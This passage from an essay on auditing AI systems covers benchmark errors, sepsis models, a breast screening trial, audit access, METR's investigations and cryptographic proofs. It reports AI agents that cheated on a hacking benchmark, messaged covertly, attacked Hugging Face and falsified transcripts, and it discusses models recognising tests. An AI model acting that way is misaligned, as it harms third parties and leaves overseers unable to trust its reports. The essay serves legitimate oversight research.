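Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24 in 2025. Some had wrong answer keys and others had ambiguous instructions. If all of these errors had led the benchmark to mark correct answers as wrong, a perfect agent would have scored 52% on the full 50 tasks.

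Removing the faulty tasks raised every agent's accuracy. Most agents also scored better at predicting their own success, because answers they were rightly confident in were no longer marked wrong. Their consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, so the faulty tasks do not explain those weaknesses.

An auditor can check a benchmark's answer key by hand before relying on it, but the 3/n bound applies to this check too. If she samples 50 answers at random from a large benchmark and finds no mistakes, about 6% of the key could still be wrong.

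A benchmark with a perfect answer key may still not measure what its name suggests. τ-bench uses simulated customers, who may be more patient or clearer than real ones. Agents with internet access can sometimes look up the answers, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Rabanser and colleagues recommend generating new variations of each task and repeating the tests over time. This would make memorised answers less useful, but someone would still have to compare the results with what happens to real customers.

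### The same model in another hospital

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a developer used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. The hiring program might have learned from data on British-trained nurses but receive applications from nurses trained in the Philippines, whose qualifications have different names. It could then fail more often, even though nobody had changed it.

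Epic, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, developed a model that warns staff which patients are at risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. Researchers often judge such models by their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63, well below Epic's own figures. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

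*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version at different hospitals found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Quoting Michigan's result for every hospital would therefore be as misleading as quoting Epic's. Some of the variation may come from how researchers define sepsis and how they count the many predictions the model makes for each patient.

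Epic then developed a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. These are clearly better than most of the earlier results, but performance still varied considerably between institutions, and most alerts were false alarms. The study recommends that each institution test the model on its own patients.

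A model's alerts can become less trustworthy in a new hospital even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose it catches 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. In a hospital where 70 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, it flags 56 of them and 93 others, so 38% of its alerts are correct. In a hospital where only 20 of 1,000 have sepsis, it flags 16 of them and 98 others, so 14% of its alerts are correct. Nurses who see about six false alarms for every real one may start to ignore all the alerts.

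Testing locally is good advice, but small hospitals have few cases to test on. If a hospital had 20 sepsis patients in a year and the model caught them all, the hospital could rule out only miss rates above about 14%.

### A randomized trial of AI in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial provides much stronger evidence than a test on past records. It randomly assigned women in the public breast screening program to standard reading, in which two radiologists examine each scan, or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the Transpara software scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, with the software's findings to help them.

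*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early analysis of 80,033 women in which screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and screening without it found 5.1, a difference just short of statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives later figures of 6.4 and 5.0, a significant increase of 29%, and reports that AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

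Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some tumours would never have caused harm. The full results, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, therefore also cover cancers diagnosed between screenings, many of which the screening had missed. In the trial of about 106,000 women, screening detected 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other, and correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than a set margin, and it did.

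The trial's result is better evidence than an AUC. Random assignment makes the groups similar in everything except how radiologists read the scans, so a difference in age or health is unlikely to explain the result. The trial also measured the software together with the people using it. Radiologists might trust a low score too much or waste time on false alarms, and a test on stored images would not reveal either problem.

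But the trial tested one way of using the software in one country's screening program. A clinic where a single radiologist normally reads each scan would start from a different baseline. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another arrangement, in which two radiologists read every scan and AI is an additional reader. That could find more cancers, but it would not save as much work. The Swedish results also don't show whether fewer women will die of breast cancer.

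The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, which the developer has since updated. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares version 1.7 with version 2.1 on Norwegian scans. Of the cancers that screening had detected, the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% and the older one to 87.1%. For cancers diagnosed between screenings, the two were almost equal, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The newer version is probably at least as good. But an update that changes which scans get a second reader could also change radiologists' workload and behaviour, and researchers can't measure those effects on stored scans. Repeating a trial of 106,000 women for every update would be impractical, so clinics will usually have to rely on weaker evidence for the version they use.

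### What a mathematical proof can guarantee

Tests and trials cover only a sample of inputs, while a proof can cover infinitely many. A neural network is a long series of calculations, so a verifier can work out the range of outputs that a given range of inputs can produce.

Suppose a tiny network calculates an applicant's score as 0.5x − 0.3y, and both x and y lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The lowest possible score is 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 1.1 = 0.12. If the cut-off is 0.10, every applicant in that range passes, and nobody has to test them one by one. In a larger network, the verifier calculates such a range for each layer and uses it as the input to the next. These ranges tend to become too wide, so the verifier may fail to prove something that is true. Exact methods avoid this problem but can take far too long on large networks.

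For the hiring program, a vendor might try to prove that changing the year of graduation alone never moves any applicant's score by more than 0.01. Such a proof would be stronger evidence than any number of paired test applications. But the program could still infer age from the length of a nurse's career, and the proof would also hold for a program that gave everyone the same score.

To prove that an algorithm is reliable in use, the vendor would need a mathematical description of every job application it might receive and the right score for each. A vendor that already had a formula for identifying good nurses would have little need to train a network. Similarly, an engineer can prove that a car's vision system gives the same answer for every image within a small numerical distance of one photograph of a pedestrian, but can't prove that it recognizes pedestrians in general, because nobody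 has an exact definition of all the images that contain one.

Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, and that the real product may meet conditions the description omits. Better proof software can reduce mistakes in the proof, but it cannot ensure that the description includes every condition the product will meet.

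Proofs may be more useful for the ordinary code around a network. If an airline's payment system blocks any refund above $100 without a human's approval, a programmer may be able to prove that no instruction from the AI agent can get around the limit. The agent could still make many small mistakes, but it couldn't issue a refund above $100 without approval.

### A claim that a third party can support

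The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends explicit claims because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. An auditor of the hiring program could support a claim like this one:

"We ran version 4.2 on 30,000 applications, drawn at random from those that British hospitals received for ward-nurse posts in 2025. Each time, it returned a score within a minute, and it returned the same score when we ran it again. We are 95% confident that it fails to do this for fewer than 1 in 10,000 such applications."

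The claim specifies the task, the conditions, what counts as a failure, the failure rate, the confidence and the version. A reader can see that it does not cover midwives, applications from abroad or the quality of the scores. To cover quality, the auditor would need a panel of nurses to judge a sample, and would probably have to accept a much higher failure rate.

A claimed failure rate depends heavily on its confidence level, which is easy to leave out. The same 30,000 clean trials support a failure rate below 1 in 6,500 with 99% confidence, or below 1 in 43,000 with 50% confidence. The lower level has some precedent, since the car industry sometimes uses 50% for components, according to Kalra and Paddock. But a vendor that advertises "fewer than one failure in 43,000" without the confidence level tells the hospital very little. Littlewood and Strigini accordingly treat a claim and the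 confidence in it as a pair in their 2011 article.

Some of the best evidence on AI systems comes close to this form. The Swedish trial has all five parts, if the cancers that screening missed count as failures. Teoh and colleagues give the task, the roads and cities, the crash rate and the uncertainty. They do not name a version, because Waymo kept changing its software during the more than three years that their 50 million miles cover.

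## Access: what a checker must see

Waymo supplied the mileage figures that the insurers' researchers used, and Meta supplied the totals that Guidehouse checked. In both cases the company decided what the outsiders saw. Black-box and white-box access are rough labels for a longer list of things a checker can ask for. Each item on that list would help her answer different questions about the hiring program.

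| What the checker gets | What she could learn about the hiring program |
|---|---|
| Decisions | The selection rate for each group |
| Scores | How far each rejected nurse fell below the cut-off, and whether a different year of graduation changes a score at all |
| Activations (the numbers the program calculates between the application and the score) | Whether the program has worked out an applicant's age from other details |
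| Weights, with permission to retrain a copy | Which small changes to an application would reverse a decision, and whether a bias that the vendor trained away comes back easily |
| Training data | Whether the program learned from the hospital's own past decisions |
| Logs | What the program did with real applications, and how often recruiters overruled it |
| Documents | Which tests the vendor ran, including those with bad results |
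| Staff | Why the vendor dropped a test, and other things nobody wrote down |

### The case against relying on outputs

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that a checker who sees only an AI system's outputs can't audit it rigorously. One reason is the number of possible inputs. If a program screened application forms with just 50 yes-or-no questions, there would be about 1.1 quadrillion ways to fill in the form, and testing them all at a million a second would take almost 36 years. The checker has to guess which ones matter, so she will probably miss it if the program rejects everyone with one odd combination of answers.

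A checker who has the weights can calculate the gradient, which lists how much the score would rise or fall with a small change to each part of the input. By following it, she can move step by step towards an input on which the system fails, instead of trying inputs at random. Attackers already do something like this to models whose weights they can't see, by working out an attack on an open model and then trying it on the closed one.

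A checker who sees only outputs also can't tell which part of a system produced a result. If a chatbot doesn't explain how to make a weapon, the model may have refused, or it may have written full instructions that a filter blocked. A developer who knows the test questions can adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

Internal access can sometimes support a claim that something is absent, which is hard to show with examples. Casper and colleagues consider a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. A checker who sees only the outputs can collect conversations in which it didn't, but these don't rule out flattery in others. With access to the chatbot's activations, the checker can train a second program to guess from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the guesses are no better than chance, the chatbot is probably not adjusting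 its answers to the user's politics, although a better program might still guess correctly. The same method could help test whether the hiring program infers a nurse's age from the length of her career.

Cen and Alur put more value on outputs, which they consider the minimum for an informative audit. Outputs are concrete evidence of how a particular system behaves, the same tests work on any kind of model, and giving access to outputs is less risky for the developer. The two positions are compatible, but Casper and colleagues surveyed other people's techniques, and neither paper measured how much each further kind of access helps a checker.

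### How much access helps

Sarah Cen has since helped to measure it. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho trained small neural networks, called probes, to do a checker's job. They varied how much of the audited model's workings a probe received, how many queries it had, and its size, which stood for the checker's computing power. A neural network calculates in layers, each of which uses the numbers from the layer before. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the raw score, and later levels added one layer at a time, from the output back towards the input. They ran every combination 64 times.

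The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues built 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes and gave the probes between 4 and 100 queries. Adding queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger probes, and enlarging the probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Giving the probes more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

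This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the outputs, and the main difficulty, as with the impact ratio, is getting enough outputs. The benefit of a larger probe may come more from the method, since a real auditor can subtract one average from the other without training a network.

The second task was to catch a developer who cheats. Suppose a regulator sends the vendor an older nurse's application and asks what the program decides. The vendor instead runs a similar application that gets the opposite decision, and reports that decision. Goyal and colleagues set up this trick on 1,500 small models. They measured the probe's success by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC of the sepsis models. Here it is the chance that the probe rates a random altered answer as more suspicious than a random honest one.

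Probes that received only the decision scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. Access to the raw score raised the average by 0.08. Adding the layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05, perhaps because that layer still contains details of the application that later layers have lost. With all of this access, the average was about 0.69, which is far from proof, though probes with more queries did better.

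The result for decisions alone is a little less damning than it sounds, because each probe judged a single answer from a model that was not in its training data and had no other answers from that model for comparison. A regulator who could query the same program thousands of times might notice that its answers contradicted one another. But a regulator who had only yes-or-no answers to a few applications could do no better than the probes, unless the vendor also supplied a mathematical proof tying each answer to a particular model.

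The third task was to detect lies by four open language models: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The models judged whether statements were true, and were sometimes told to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if a model told to deceive gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judged correctly. The probes received the question and the reply but not the instruction. Given no internal layers, they averaged 0.90 with 3,000 examples. Given only the layer nearest the output, they averaged 0.92 with 100 examples and 0.98 with 3,000. Each further layer added at most 0.01.

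The same probes did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With all the access and examples available, their average fell from 0.99 to 0.67, so they would rate a random honest reply as more suspicious than a random lie about a third of the time. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing on one kind of lie, in which a model under pressure to avoid harm gives a different answer from its usual one. More access or more examples sometimes made the results worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise an instruction to lie, not just lying.

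So Casper and colleagues were right about two of the three tasks, with a large qualification. Internal access helped to detect lies of a familiar kind, but the lies a regulator most needs to catch may be ones nobody has examples of. For the fairness gap, a regulator would do better to ask for more applicants' records than for the weights. A law requiring white-box access for every audit would therefore require the wrong thing for some. Goyal and colleagues want rules to specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. This would also let checkers negotiate, so one who can't get the activations might accept more queries instead.

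The models in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs each, and the lies came from a benchmark. A bigger limitation is that Goyal and colleagues didn't test the value of training data, logs, documents or interviews, which were a large part of Casper and colleagues' argument.

### Four levels of assurance

The access a checker needs also depends on how much she must guard against deception. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit, called AI Assurance Levels, and at each higher level the auditors take less on trust.

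Auditors at level 1, the highest level in practice as of January 2026, would find out if the hiring program did badly in their own tests, but probably not if the vendor had run a damning test last year and left it out of the file. At level 2, they see more private information, rely less on the vendor's statements and look at the company as a whole. They would have a fair chance of finding the missing test in the records or hearing about it from an employee, but a vendor that forged its records could still fool them. Level 3 auditors would make even fewer assumptions and examine the full range of relevant systems and procedures, but only level 4 auditors could rule out serious deception.

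Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet achievable for technical and organisational reasons, so no auditor can currently rule out deception by a determined developer.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately, but many found a way to leave one another messages, and hundreds then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Goyal and colleagues, California's SB 53, which is mainly about death, injury and catastrophic risk, did not require OpenAI to report the incident. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, to investigate, and the two negotiated what METR could see.

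METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of an investigation at OpenAI. Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13, and could redact any non-public information from the report. The investigators couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for data, and they spoke with nine researchers in some depth.

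The investigators had less than black-box access to the main model, but they still learned a great deal from the logs. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They established that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. New tests of the model could hardly have shown what these 1,200 copies of it had done in July. The attack grew out of attempts to cheat on the benchmark, and some agents had worked out how to falsify parts of their own transcripts.

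The weakness of this evidence is that OpenAI selected it. At first, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them a much larger set. They then randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

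Other auditors could use this check wherever two records of the same events exist. But even if all 100 messages had matched, up to 3% of messages could still have come from agents without a transcript, by the 3/n bound. Both records also came from OpenAI, so the check could not reveal anything missing from both.

Some problems would have remained even with unlimited access. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The cases the investigators found were small and easy to spot, but the investigators couldn't rule out more skilful tampering. Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens, far too much for the investigators to read themselves, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. The reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators took some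 time to notice, and METR couldn't rule out that these agents had lied.

The agreed dates left out events that OpenAI had itself disclosed. At a security conference on August 5, it said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and that they went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after July 13. Both were outside METR's scope, as was the question of whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI's own report covers events before and after the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims, so outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for what happened outside the agreed dates.

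### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much more time at Anthropic, where it studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there between August 12 and October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

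Their access also let them compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. METR read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put its central estimate in that version just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate, but nobody could have learned how close that estimate was to a doubling by querying the model.

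The public saw much less than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow its progress.

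Readers can still examine the benchmark figures, which Bot Mutiny reports as a speed-up of 1.9 times, or 1.4 times with other developers' models included. But they can't check why METR settled on about two, and have to trust its judgment of evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

### Secrets and compromises

OpenAI mainly limited what the investigators could examine, while Anthropic mainly limited what they could publish. Restrictions on access and publication do not always have the same justification.

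Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Goyal and colleagues note that even with black-box access, outsiders can use queries to copy a model's abilities, extract its training data or find ways around its safeguards. Access can also compromise privacy. At the hospital, the logs that would help a checker most are full of nurses' names and job histories.

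Casper and colleagues describe several ways to protect secrets while still letting checkers in:

- A checker could run her analyses on the developer's computers through a remote connection, without being able to copy the weights. She might first write her tests on a mock version of the model, and the developer would then run them on the real one.
- She could work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries into nuclear facilities on a similar principle.
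- She could accept the same kind of legal duties of confidentiality as a financial auditor.

Remote access is still hard to design, because someone who collects enough of a model's internal numbers may be able to reconstruct its weights. But Casper and colleagues think such measures could reduce the risk of a leak to about the level a developer already accepts from its own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire. This seems to me the best answer to the trade-secrets argument, and Anthropic has partly accepted it. In October, after signing the White House accord, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access".

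Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few of the auditors, on site, and using AI to summarise anything too sensitive to share directly. AI summaries look risky after METR's experience with its AI assistants at OpenAI, particularly if the company's own model writes the summaries.

All these arrangements help the checker, but not the public, see the evidence. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, thinks the public's lack of access matters more in AI than in most industries. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. Auditors therefore have no agreed test to apply in private, and researchers can't develop one if they must rely on judgments they can't examine.

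Her argument is weak for the hiring program, because a regulator can say in advance how to calculate an impact ratio, and very little would be lost by checking the hospital's records confidentially. It is much stronger for the work at Anthropic, where METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Legislators could also take the decision away from the company. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full report. Officials could then see the evidence without competitors necessarily seeing it, which would address much of Anthropic's stated concern. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wants AI companies to give investigators the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. If companies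 won't do this voluntarily, the commenter would consider a law requiring it after sufficiently serious incidents. At OpenAI, an investigator with those powers could have followed the message boards back to May.

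## Whether the system tested is the system in use

An auditor with full access to the hiring program would still examine only one version of it over a few weeks, and the hospital might rely on her conclusion for years. The vendor may change the program in that time. It may also have given her a version that is never used on real applicants, or the program may have behaved differently because it detected that it was being tested. In any of these cases, an accurate report on the system she tested could mislead the hospital about the one it uses.

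### Updates and substitutions

A hosted language model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can change it without users noticing. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen and colleagues asked two versions of GPT-4, released three months apart, whether various numbers were prime. The March version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%, which is about as good as guessing. A system's behavior can also change while the model's weights stay the same. If the hiring program runs on a language model, the vendor could add "prefer recent graduates" to its instructions, and older nurses would probably get lower scores. The audit might also not apply if the hospital used a program audited on nurses to choose porters, which is a case of distribution shift.

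Some providers may run something other than the model they advertise. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists ways they could save money by doing this, including using a smaller model at busy times, using less precise weights, reducing the amount of reasoning, or returning a stored answer to a similar question. Customers can rarely tell from the text they receive. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) adds that such a swap would invalidate any benchmark results researchers obtained through the service.

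In 2024 Irena Gao and colleagues compared 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had released. Eleven services gave a detectably different mix of answers from the released weights. These differences could have arisen without cheating, because, as *API-TAIL* (2026) points out, an honest provider also chooses settings, such as default instructions and how random the answers are, and usually doesn't document them. Whatever the cause, an audit of Llama on one service may not hold for Llama on another.

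A provider that swaps the model for only some requests is much harder to catch. Suppose the audited model puts forward 22% of applicants and a cheaper one puts forward 12%. If the provider uses the cheaper model for everyone, an auditor needs about 66 applications to bring her margin of error down to the ten-point gap. If it uses the cheaper model for one application in ten, the gap is one point and she needs about 6,600. The method in *API-TAIL* gets more information from each answer by calculating how likely the advertised model was to write it, but the auditor needs the model's weights to run a local copy.

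### Evidence arranged for the auditor

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known precedent for a product that performs differently in tests than in use. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of programming the cars to detect official emissions tests and limit their pollution only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The official testers had measured the exhaust correctly, and researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the difference by measuring it on ordinary roads.

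Researchers call the equivalent for algorithms *fairwashing*, which means making an unfair system look fair to the people checking it. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that regulation and public image both give platforms an incentive to appear fair, whether or not they are. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor who sees only the answers from one interface provided by the platform cannot detect any manipulation that keeps those answers within the fairness limit. Her conclusion therefore applies only to the interface, not to the platform as a whole. The proof shows that such manipulation could go undetected, but is not evidence that many platforms do it.

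As with the cars, the best defence is a second source of evidence that the company doesn't control. The hospital has its own record of the scores real applicants received, which the auditor could compare with the scores the vendor reports for the same applications. If 300 randomly chosen records all match, the 3/n bound puts the share of altered scores below about 1 in 100. The comparison would expose altered decisions that Goyal and colleagues' probes could not detect from the decisions alone.

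### Models that recognise a test

A language model can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to do so. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Two of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The newest closed models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

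Models also comment unprompted that they may be in a test. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the rate of such comments in tests rose from 20% to 80% over the model's training. Counting these comments probably understates recognition, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead examined the activations of six models and found that all six distinguished test prompts from real ones internally.

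A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently because of it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. But it also describes a model that researchers had trained to behave differently in tests. In another case it describes, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model it was testing seemed to recognise the evaluation. That was the right decision if the evaluator couldn't tell how the model would behave if it didn't recognise the evaluation.

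Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. It correctly classifies 80% of test conversations and misclassifies 10% of real ones as tests. It therefore misbehaves in 0.9% of real conversations, but an auditor who runs 1,000 tests should expect only about two failures, a rate of 0.2%. Running 100,000 tests would make her estimate of the 0.2% rate more precise, but it would not bring that estimate closer to 0.9%.

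A pass is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use if the model can recognise tests, unless the auditor can show that recognition made no difference. A fail is usually more informative, though Li and colleagues note that a model might also behave badly because it has inferred that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Logs of real use avoid this problem, but an auditor checking a model before release doesn't have them.

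### Tying an answer to an audited model

Cryptography can help with substitution. The vendor first makes a *commitment*, a short string calculated from the program's weights. Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, give its two essential properties. The string reveals nothing about the weights, and nobody can feasibly find different weights that match it. The vendor then uses *zero-knowledge proofs*, which let it convince others that a calculation on secret numbers gave a certain result without revealing the numbers. For the hiring program, the process could work like this:

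1. The vendor publishes a commitment to version 4.2.
2. The auditor chooses 1,000 applications and a measure, such as the impact ratio for men and women. The vendor runs the program on them and publishes the result, 0.88, with a proof that the committed weights produced it.
3. When a nurse applies, the vendor sends her score with another proof, which shows that the same weights produced it from her application.
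4. The nurse, or the hospital on her behalf, checks both proofs against the published commitment. If the vendor has swapped the program since the audit, it can't produce a valid proof for her score.

In these proofs, every step of the program's calculation has to satisfy an equation, such as a × b − c = 0. In many systems, the vendor combines these equations into one polynomial that equals zero everywhere if every step is correct. If any step is wrong, the polynomial equals zero at no more than d points, where d is its degree. The checker picks a point at random and tests whether the polynomial equals zero there. With a degree of one million and 2^124 points to choose from, a false calculation would pass about once in 2 × 10^31 attempts. The vendor also mixes random numbers into the values it reveals, so that the check doesn't give away the weights.

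### What proofs cost

The calculation is easy to describe, but proving it takes a lot of computation. Yadav and colleagues certify one decision at a time, showing how far an applicant's other details could vary without her sex or race affecting the decision. Their method works only for small, simple networks, and *Certified but Private* (2026) reports that the proving time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

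*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) lets the customer choose what to calculate. The developer commits to its training data and weights, proves that training on that data produced those weights, and then proves the result of the customer's calculation. *FairZK* (2025) handled larger models by calculating a limit on unfairness from the weights and summary statistics, without running the model on individual people's data.

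Language models need far more computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an earlier system, zkLLM. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported its speed. The same month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described a system that proves a whole reply, including every random choice of word.

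| System | Model | Time or cost of proving |
|---|---|---|
| FairProof (2024) | Small networks | About 1.2 minutes per decision |
| Trustless audits (2024) | Recommender system; image classifier | From $10; from $108 |
| FairZK (2025) | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |
| zkLLM, as timed in 2026 | 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds per answer |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
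| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion parameters | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens |

The rows measure different things on different computers, but the models that people can prove anything about have clearly become much larger. Proving still takes much more computation than running the model. Solberg reports that it takes 41 to 50 times as long, and Pogorelec puts FlashProve's overhead at about 72 times per GPU, or 94 times under the heaviest load. This would be prohibitively expensive for a chatbot with millions of users, but it might not matter for a hospital. At the 6.4 cents that Solberg reports for 4,096 tokens, proving the scores for 1,000 applications of that length would cost $64.

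The newest systems also have gaps. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token of the reply. Sable doesn't hide the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal them, so it suits models whose weights are already public. Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, which changes some of its answers. Sable's version of one model chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of cases. An auditor's findings therefore apply to the hospital's system only if the auditor tests the whole-number version and the hospital uses it.

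Song tries to avoid this by proving a random sample of the ordinary model's work. Sampling catches large substitutions more reliably than small ones. If half of the work is wrong, 20 random samples will all miss it about once in a million tries, but if 5% is wrong, they will miss it 36% of the time. At Song's default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation in every reply and still pass.

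### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof certifies only that someone did a calculation correctly. If the vendor chose the 1,000 applications, it could leave out everyone over fifty, or even make the applications up, and still prove that the impact ratio for men and women was 0.88. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not protect against manipulated data.

*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) offers a partial solution by proving fairness over real customers' queries. Each customer supplies a commitment to her own query, so the provider can't alter it before the audit. In the hiring program, this would stop the vendor from changing a nurse's application once it was submitted. Someone would still have to decide whether the impact ratio was the right measure and which groups to compare.

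A proof would also not help with a model that recognises tests, because the model tested and the model in use are the same. The commitment would match and every proof would be valid, but the model could still behave differently with real users. A proof could cover the vendor's instructions to a language model, provided the vendor commits to them along with the weights.

### Attestation by secure hardware

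Some chips can provide evidence of what they are running, through a process called *attestation*. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When a server starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it with this key. The software can then check the model's weights. The hospital confirms the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprint with the one in the auditor's report. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a related use, in which customers' data is readable only on servers shown to be trustworthy.

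Attestation avoids the heavy computation needed to prove every step, and *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends secure hardware for settings where people are willing to trust it. Song points out that the hospital would have to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and trust that the chip doesn't leak its secrets. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that current systems offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and are impractical for the largest models.

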